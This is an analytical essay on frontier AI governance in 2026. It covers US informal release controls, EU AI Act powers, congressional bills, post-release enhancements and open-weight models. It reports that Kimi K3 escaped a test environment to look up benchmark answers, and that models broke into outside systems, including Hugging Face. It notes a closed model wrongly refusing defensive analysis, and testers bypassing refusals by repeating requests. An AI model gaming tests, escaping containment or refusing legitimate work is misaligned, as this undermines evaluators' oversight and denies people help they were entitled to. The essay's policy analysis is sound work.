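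Critics call this arrangement de facto licensing. No statute requires companies to get approval before a release, but they seek it anyway because they expect trouble if they go ahead without it. After what happened to Fable 5, a developer had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing a request from the White House. An ordinary licensing law also makes release depend on an authority's approval, but it normally sets out what the company must show, how long the authority may take, and where the company can appeal.

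The government wrote some rules but kept them secret. It presented a framework to leading companies on 4 August, and Nolan (2026) described its contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, drawing on accounts from people who knew about it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a "national-security risk", but a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either term. Developers may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from various parts of the administration. Models with downloadable weights, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington, appear to fall outside the framework.

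People who disagree about regulation objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally favours light rules, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that looked more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Politico reported that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation had already reached a similar view in June (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*).

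Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook known only to the companies could not protect the public. On 9 September it published a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urging Trump to release the text. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) noted that the large companies had read the rules, while officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders could not establish, starting with which models it covers.

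The government's next step was public but had even less force. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump. He called it "almost like a Constitution in a way" (Singh, 2026, *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document*). Its four points cover internal controls, staff with enough power to apply them, outside assessment, and an independent board committee to review progress. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. None of the points, as he describes them, requires a company to withhold a model that fails a test.

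In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

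The US government used informal power to get a frontier model taken offline without waiting years for Congress, which no arrangement in 2023 could have done. If testers found an imminent danger tomorrow, many people would be glad that someone in Washington could intervene with a phone call.

This power is not dependably tied to test results. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a threshold and a duty to act, but no outside authority could enforce them. In 2026 the US government has the authority to stop a release, and a sanction that companies fear, but it has no public threshold and no duty to act. Officials could stop a harmless model for reasons unrelated to safety, or let a dangerous one through because they favoured its developer. Outsiders could not easily tell that either had happened, since the government publishes neither its standards nor its reasons. This informal power therefore fills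 part of the gap in authority, but it makes abuse easier, and a new administration could abandon it immediately.

### Europe's legal powers

Unlike the US federal government, the European Union has a published law that includes a power to stop a release. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

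Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents and, in certain circumstances, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to give it access, which is the kind of legal right that AISI does not have.

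The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses, or that denies access for an evaluation, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers let the Commission act and impose penalties, but the threshold for using them remains vague. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, and under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, developers set their own criteria for accepting such risks. The Commission may disagree with a company's criteria, but it has no agreed numerical limit to judge them against.

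The Act also doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before they put a model on sale. The Commission can act afterwards, but a slow investigation would leave the public exposed. Like a British ban, a Commission order would apply only in the home market, so criminals elsewhere could go on using the model.

### Three proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, American legislators had three serious proposals before them, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

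The oldest is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first version in July, with sponsors from both parties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which praised that version, it would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment and would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides those laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

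| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
| Notable feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |
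| Backing | Trahan, with talks continuing with Obernolte | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives of both parties |

A licence and a power to block differ mainly in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under MONITOR, a model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it, so a slow review would delay the company. If the regulator had only a power to block, the model would go on sale unless somebody intervened in time, so a slow review could expose the public to the model's risks. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would at least do so in a statute that companies and the public could read.

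The SAFE AI Act has the widest scope. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and again before release. The regulator could limit how quickly capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but the Act's weakness is that most of its other measures would wait 18 months, long enough for several generations of models to appear. During that time, the secretary would have few settled standards for deciding when to halt a model.

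All three face a president who still opposed federal AI legislation as of late September. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes a vote more likely, but the president could still veto them.

Pressure for binding rules grew after AI agents broke into outside systems that summer. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and enforceable standards set by the government. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

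### Objections to a stop power

The power to stop a release could hold back many harmless models to catch a few dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 50 frontier models a year, two of them dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it will flag about 1.8 dangerous models and 4.8 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms will be false. Each false alarm costs a company sales and keeps a useful product from its customers.

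A regulator can ban fewer harmless models by responding in stages. A first alarm would lead only to a short delay and a second test, and the regulator would ban a model only if it failed both. If the second test is equally accurate and independent of the first, 0.5 harmless models a year will fail both, against 1.6 dangerous ones, so most bans would be justified. However, the regulator would miss dangerous models a little more often, and real tests are seldom fully independent because evaluators tend to share methods and blind spots.

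Whoever can stop a model's release can also use that power to punish a company for its politics or to favour its competitor. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly known as CAISI, is supposed to be independent, but in November the Associated Press reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

Supporters of legislation reply that secrecy makes political interference easier. Trahan argued in August that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal would make a biased decision easier to expose and reverse. Biased decisions would still be possible, and the current bills give politicians considerable power. The SAFE AI Act, for instance, would give the commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet,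 the power to block a release.

A month's delay can make a company less competitive when rivals launch models on the same day, which is why industry and government haggled over whether the delay should be 14, 30 or 90 days. Foreign developers might catch up while American ones waited, especially developers of open-weight models that no American regulator could effectively recall.

A common rule, though, removes much of the disadvantage among the companies it covers. Anthropic gave up its promise because it did not want to stop alone, and a law that stopped its American rivals under the same conditions would address that concern. It wouldn't address the concern about Chinese developers, which matters more or less depending on how far behind they are and how long the stops last. Delaying a model with a serious flaw by a few weeks seems a small sacrifice, but an open-ended halt would be much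 harder to sustain without an international agreement.

Experts disagree about how much help with a weapon is too much, so a regulator with the power to stop a release might have to use it based on little more than instinct. This is the hardest objection to answer, because the US government already has roughly this kind of power, without a standard for using it. The revised FRONTIER Act would have some of the same weakness, since it sets no binding federal safety standards.

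People who disagree about borderline cases can still agree about extreme ones. A regulator could begin by publishing a few high thresholds that nearly everyone accepts, then tighten or loosen them as evidence came in. Companies would still judge many borderline models themselves, as they do now, but the testers in the pathogen example could take their finding to the regulator if the model's help was dangerous enough.

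Even a well-written law needs enough staff to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal to make release depend on an assessment, argues that such a requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. It suggests that with about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry of assessors. But if Congress required approval without funding enough evaluators, the regulator would have to either delay sound models or approve models it had barely examined.

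## Changes to a model after it has been tested

A test before release covers one version of a model, run in one particular way. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can keep changing it, and customers can change almost everything around it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't depend on a better underlying model, and argue that these gains make testing before release a less effective safeguard. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, so they know the problem well, but their employer would benefit if, as they propose, the firms that build on its models took on more of the responsibility.

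### Four ways a model can change

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when companies that sign it should reassess a model. The last column of this table applies its rules to the main kinds of change.

| Change | Who makes it | What the developer can see | Does it call for a new assessment under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|---|
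| Routine update | The developer | The whole change | Yes, before launch, if it materially alters the model's abilities or tendencies |
| Fine-tuning for a customer | The customer chooses the data and the developer runs the training | The data and the resulting model | Unclear, because it depends on which of them counts as having modified the model |
| Tools and agent software | The developer, customers or other firms | Requests and answers, but often not the software that produces the requests | Yes, once the developer knows that abilities or uses have changed materially |
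| More computation per answer | The developer raises a limit, or a customer sends more requests | Its own limits and each account's usage | Yes for a large enough rise in the limit, but probably not for a customer's extra requests |

A developer knows what it changed in a routine update but has to run tests to learn the effects. For example, an update that makes a model better at long programming tasks may also make it better at hacking. Goemans and colleagues also warn that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, by accident or on purpose. They expect updates to become harder to track if developers build models that keep learning while people use them. A model that changed every day would have no fixed version to test, but today's models mostly don't learn during use, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones.

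Fine-tuning for customers creates many private versions of a model. The developer could test each one, since the training happens on its own servers, but even the automated question sets that AISI uses take days to run. A developer with thousands of customised versions would need a much quicker check for most of them and would have to reserve thorough tests for customers whose data looked worrying.

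Agent software, often called a scaffold, splits a job into steps, gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools including a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Outside groups with far fewer resources have since built systems that help find such flaws. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a spying campaign. Anthropic was able to disrupt the campaign because the model ran on its servers, but the group had already used the scaffold by then.

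How much a scaffold helps a model varies considerably. *AgentSynth* (2025) tested models on computer tasks, first alone and then with a scaffold, software that added planning and self-checking. The scaffold roughly doubled the weaker models' success rate on the easiest tasks, but even the best combination of model and scaffold had only modest success on the hardest.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, with the same tasks and conditions for each. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would need less help from scaffolds. Models from other companies did not show the same benefit from the multi-agent scaffold. A test with one scaffold is therefore a poor guide to what a customer might achieve with another, and better models won't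 necessarily solve this problem.

A model can also do more if it uses more computation on each answer, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts. Suppose each attempt at a hacking task has an independent 1% chance of success. A tester who allows ten attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing a success. An attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance, and can easily tell which attempts worked. The developer may notice 300 similar requests from one account, but they would be harder to spot if the attacker spread them over many accounts.

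Some customers also have data or equipment that the developer lacks. A government might connect a model to classified data on software flaws, and a laboratory might connect one to specialised equipment. The developer can't test these combinations without the customer's cooperation, and may never learn what the combined systems can do.

### Measuring an enhancement

A post-training enhancement is any later addition, such as tools, a scaffold or more computation per answer, that raises what a trained model can do. Researchers compare enhancements by their compute-equivalent gain, *G*. This is the factor by which training computation would have to rise to produce the same improvement. They calculate it in three steps:

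1. Take a model trained with *C* operations, add the enhancement and measure its score on a benchmark.
2. Estimate *C′*, the number of operations needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the enhancement.
3. Divide the second figure by the first, so that *G* = *C′* / *C*.

The enhanced model's effective computation is then *C* × *G*.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known estimates of *G*, calculated from other researchers' published results rather than new experiments. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second model trained to recognise correct answers picked the best. The pair outscored a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so *G* was above 26. Training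 the second model took only about 0.05% as much computation as the original training, although each final answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

Most of the enhancements studied had a *G* above 5, and some were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so far more organisations can afford to improve a frontier model than the few that can afford to train one.

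These figures are rough and describe models from 2023 and earlier. Researchers may choose benchmarks on which their own methods do well. A very large *G* can also mean that extra training barely helps with a task, rather than that the enhancement is powerful. For example, training a model to follow instructions had a *G* of more than 3,900 for following instructions, but no benefit on many other language tests. It is also unsafe to multiply the figures, because Davidson and colleagues suspect that enhancements for the same task overlap, so two enhancements with a *G* of 5 each may together give much less than 25.

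A newer estimate concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch's researchers plotted the scores of earlier OpenAI models against their training computation, then used the curve to estimate how much more computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They estimated about 9 times as much for a set of graduate-level science questions. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, including Anthropic's, this multiple, *G*, ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

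That gain came from special training and longer thinking combined. A comparison of Claude models suggested that the two contributed about equally, which would make each worth a factor of about three. The distinction matters because a developer has to produce a new version of the model to add the training, but can lengthen the thinking of a version it has already tested. Epoch AI stressed that its data were thin and that it had partly guessed which models were built on which.

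MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, estimating that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. But this estimate compares new models with old ones, so it doesn't show how much an old model gains after its test. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* concludes that the data are too sparse for good predictions, and calls for experiments on dangerous abilities in particular. Such experiments would be more useful than more maths scores, because a method that makes a model better at school algebra may not make it better at helping someone grow a virus.

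### Thresholds based on training computation

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ in Biden's executive order of 2023, so the developer would have had no duty under that threshold to report its tests. Then somebody adds an enhancement with a *G* of 5:

3 × 10²⁵ × 5 = 1.5 × 10²⁶

On the tasks that the enhancement helps with, the model is now comparable to one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold. Any *G* greater than about 3.3 would have put it there. But if the enhancement required extra training worth 1% of the original, the model's actual total would be 3.03 × 10²⁵, and the developer would still have had nothing to report. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would cover this model from the start, but a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations could be enhanced in the same way and stay below that threshold.

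In *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Caparelli Piochi argues that current rules treat training as the source of a model's ability, even though the computation used to run the model also matters. He identifies three regulatory gaps.

He calls the first gap "threshold decoupling", meaning that a developer can keep training below a legal threshold and make up the difference by using more computation when the model runs. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched the reported performance of o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. R1 had also been specially trained to reason, so part of its success came from more efficient training, which makes training computation an even weaker guide to ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*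 explains why OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5.

"Evaluation staleness" arises when testers give a model a fixed amount of computation per answer and customers later use it with more. Caparelli Piochi notes that smaller models reasoning at length can outperform models fourteen times their size at standard settings. A reassuring result at the standard setting could therefore be out of date as soon as a developer raises the computation limit, even though the model's weights have not changed.

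"Reasoning opacity" concerns a model's working notes, which an auditor could use to spot a dangerous ability after release. But some developers hide these notes, and even visible ones may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The gaps compound when a model works as an agent. Caparelli Piochi imagines a cybersecurity agent whose underlying model scores below every danger threshold when it answers single questions. Once it can run code and search the web, the same model can look for weak points, try one attack after another and read about newly disclosed flaws. Testers who examined only its answers to single questions would miss these abilities.

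Toby Ord warned in 2025 that a rapid increase in the computation used to run models could "derail" governance based on thresholds for training computation (*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*). *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a milder view emerging among researchers, that the thresholds are still useful as a first screen but not sufficient on their own. This seems right, since a regulator needs a simple way to decide which models to examine first, and training computation is at least fairly easy to count.

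Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the most reasoning they allow per request, test for dangerous abilities at that maximum, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough. Testing at the maximum would be a clear improvement, but a per-request limit doesn't stop a customer from making a thousand requests and keeping the best answer.

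### Retests and safety margins

The simplest remedy is to test the model again. Anthropic's 2023 policy required retests both at a fixed interval and after a fixed gain in effective compute. Retesting at a fixed interval catches gradual improvements that nobody has noticed. Sudden jumps are caught by retesting after a set gain, but only if someone is measuring those gains.

Signatories to the EU code run quick tests at "trigger points" they choose themselves, which may depend on time, training, users' access, tools or computation per answer. If they have reason to think a change has undermined their case for the model's safety, they carry out a full assessment. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish that assessment before customers get the new version. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

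A developer can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies, and access to tools and the like have not changed, if it will launch a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The first exception is slightly circular, since a developer may need to test a model to know that its abilities haven't changed. A bigger weakness is that the developer decides which changes are "material", and it can hardly respond to a customer's private scaffold if it doesn't know the scaffold exists.

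Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, research papers and code-sharing sites for new ways to improve models, then reassess the models already on sale. They also suggest that evaluators ask what an attacker with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, because nobody can realistically find its absolute limit. Both ideas are sensible, but a developer who watches public sites will learn little about methods that criminals keep private.

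A safety margin allows for improvements that nobody has discovered yet. Davidson and colleagues recommend introducing protections before a model reaches a dangerous level, to leave room for later improvements. Evaluators can add this margin by requiring fewer successes before they count an ability as present.

It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. For a model just below the warning line, the factor of six in Anthropic's 2023 policy would cover an enhancement with a *G* of 5 but not one with a *G* of 20. Nor would it cover a *G* of 5 combined with a doubling of training computation, which together make a factor of ten. A margin of 20 would cover both cases but would also impose expensive protections on many models that were nowhere near dangerous. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer who monitors how customers use a model, and can cut them off, may need less of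 a margin. This is an advantage of keeping a model on one's own servers.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Regulators could instead place duties on whoever makes the change. The EU AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) also count anyone else who modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

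The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will meet this threshold "only in exceptional circumstances", and that their documentation needs to cover just the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, a modifier who meets the threshold must also assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

For the model in the earlier example, a modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to become a provider. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original training computation would take 3 × 10²³ operations, about 3% of that threshold. A new scaffold might use no training computation. The rule will therefore miss most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied, including some of the most powerful.

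The Commission reasonably wanted to spare small firms from producing a frontier developer's paperwork every time they adapted a model for a task such as answering customers' emails. Most such adaptations are harmless, and the Commission expects the rule to matter more as modifications grow. But the amount of computation used is a poor way to separate harmless adaptations from dangerous ones, because a small amount of training on the wrong material can add more risk than a large amount on customer emails. A better rule might add a second test based on purpose or measured ability, so that a firm selling an unusually capable hacking agent would have to evaluate it however little training the firm had done.

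When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may still have a duty even if the customer doesn't, because the developer's obligations continue throughout the model's life. If a customer fine-tunes the model through the developer's service, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification. Control of the weights is an important factor, which suggests that the developer would be treated as having made it. The developer is also best able to run the tests.

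### Developers already retest major versions

Leading developers do test their major new versions, which addresses much of the problem. They also replace their models quickly. Anthropic announced two new models in September 2026. If a new model without any additions is stronger than last year's model with every known enhancement, people can learn roughly how bad things could get by testing the new one. The underlying model also limits what a scaffold can achieve, and Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the most impressive systems relied on models at or near the frontier.

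Developers can even train a new model to do for itself what a scaffold did for an older one, so that ordinary tests of the new version will detect the gain. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments on models trained on nested brackets and a maze-like puzzle. Whether a model could absorb a scaffold's strategy seemed to depend on the model's size, the number of reasoning steps it could take and the complexity of the strategy. The next version may therefore absorb simple scaffolds but not complicated ones, which a developer testing only its own product may never try.

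Testing by version also misses changes made without a new version number. A developer may double the permitted reasoning time in a minor update, or a customer may build a better agent three months after launch. Goemans and colleagues add that, even if the most dangerous abilities remain limited to frontier models, cheap enhancements give more people access to abilities that only a few had before. Testing a new frontier model does little to show how many people can now do serious harm with last year's model.

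Developers need to retest major versions, as well as models they already sell when they change the settings or when outsiders find a much better way to use them. A company that runs its own model can manage this, because it can repeat a test on the current version and restrict access if the result is bad, but it can no longer restrict access once it has published the weights.

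## Models whose weights are published

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch how people use it, block dangerous requests, correct faults or switch the model off. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the company cannot regain this control, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors.

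Anthropic was able to disable Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the American directive in June, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If Anthropic had published the weights, the directive would not have affected anyone who had already downloaded them.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight families, while OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source. Claude and the main GPT models are available only as a service. Open-source models are rare near the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.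 Outsiders can therefore study the weights of these models but not their training data.

### Why the test matters more and reveals less

Suppose testers miss a flaw that lets criminals do $10 million of damage a month. If the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer notices the problem after two months, the developer can stop the damage at $20 million. If the developer has published the weights and the model stays useful to criminals for three years, the damage could reach $360 million. The same testing mistake would then cost 18 times as much, so a developer should demand much stronger evidence before publishing a model's weights than before launching it as a service.

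Some faults appear only after a model's weights are published. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the model escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could try to fix the behaviour in its next model, but it could not correct the copies of K3 that people already had.

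A test also reveals less about an open-weight model, because other people will modify it. Further training can easily remove a model's habit of refusing harmful requests, and attackers may not need to retrain it at all. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times. A good score on a safeguard test therefore provides little reassurance, and the developer needs to know what the model can do after a skilled attacker has worked on it.

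Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous they could be made. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the researchers trained one version on biological threat tasks with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Both versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss only slightly increased what was possible in biology. This is a much better test than trying to get past the finished model's refusals. But the researchers could use only the methods they knew in 2025, and the weights will still be available when somebody invents better ones.

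Open weights solve one problem with testing by consent. AISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download, and the developer can't limit its requests or end its access. Other researchers can repeat the tests and check the results. But testers gain this freedom only after the developer has decided to publish the weights, which is the decision the tests were supposed to inform.

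### How far open-weight models trail

In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points.

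Most of the other capable open models are also Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, as Hedlin (2026) noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private tests may well be the better guide.

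All these figures compare released models. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the best existing models than the figures indicate.

AISI's hacking tests suggest that the lag between open and closed models is shrinking. For most of 2025 it was six to ten months. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI had fewer of these simulations and trusted the comparison less. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their full ability.

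### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of publishing a model is the danger it adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. Suppose *N* people attempt an attack, a successful attack causes harm *H*, and the new model raises each person's chance of success from *p₀* to *p₁*. The marginal risk is then

*N* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *H*

This assumes that the same number of people try. An easier method might also attract more of them, which would increase the risk further.

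Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the added risk from open models central to the debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone who claimed that open models were dangerous to name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and show what risk open models added and how hard it would be to defend against. They applied this standard to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research could not establish how much risk open models added.

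The US government adopted similar reasoning in July 2024. Biden's executive order had asked for a report on open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote it. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for now, collect evidence, and act if the danger became clear.

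This was a reasonable position in 2024. The lag on general ability has not obviously changed since then. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out that same month. But a model a few months behind the frontier can now do far more, and AISI and its American counterpart have produced the kind of evidence NTIA said it lacked. They tested Kimi K3 in a simulated multi-step network attack. According to TechInformed, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies judged K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

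Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding on a single release, but it can mislead over a series of them. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success today, and each new open model adds two percentage points. After ten releases the chance is 30%, although each developer could truthfully say that its own model added very little. A regulator could avoid this by measuring the total increase since a fixed date as well as the increase from each release.

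How much risk an open-weight release adds depends on what people can already do without it. The best existing open-weight model is usually a fairer baseline than a closed model, though a developer may point out that a closed model is just as good at hacking. The closed model's owner can block the request, notice a pattern of attacks and ban the account, so an attacker may get much less out of it than its test scores suggest.

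### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Supporters of open weights claim several benefits, some better supported than others.

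Researchers can study an open model's inner workings and build on it without asking permission. AISI uses open weights for some of its own safety research, and Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone. Most of these benefits don't require the most dangerous models. For the few studies that do need them, a developer could give the weights to vetted researchers under contract, although it would then control who can scrutinise its model.

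Supporters also argue that public scrutiny makes models safer, as it often does with open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, developers publish a fix and most users want to install it. But someone who wants to exploit a missing safeguard in a published model keeps the old copy. Scrutiny therefore improves later models and helps defenders learn of flaws, but does much less to fix the model already in circulation.

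The argument from competition is stronger. Open models give customers cheaper alternatives and prevent a few companies from controlling access to AI. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A rule that applied only to very capable models would spare universities and most start-ups, but it would still affect Moonshot and DeepSeek, the open developers that compete most directly with Anthropic and OpenAI. The concern about market power would therefore remain.

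Privacy is probably the hardest benefit to replace. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone, and no company or foreign government can suddenly withdraw the model. After what happened to Fable 5, customers outside the United States have good reason to value that continued access. But criminals get the same privacy, and nobody has found a way to limit it to hospitals.

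Finally, the letter's signatories argued that wide access helps defenders. A good example came soon after, in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model wrongly treated the request as hacking and refused. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

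Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning open weights as a category, but he doubted that defenders would always gain more than attackers. He worried that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

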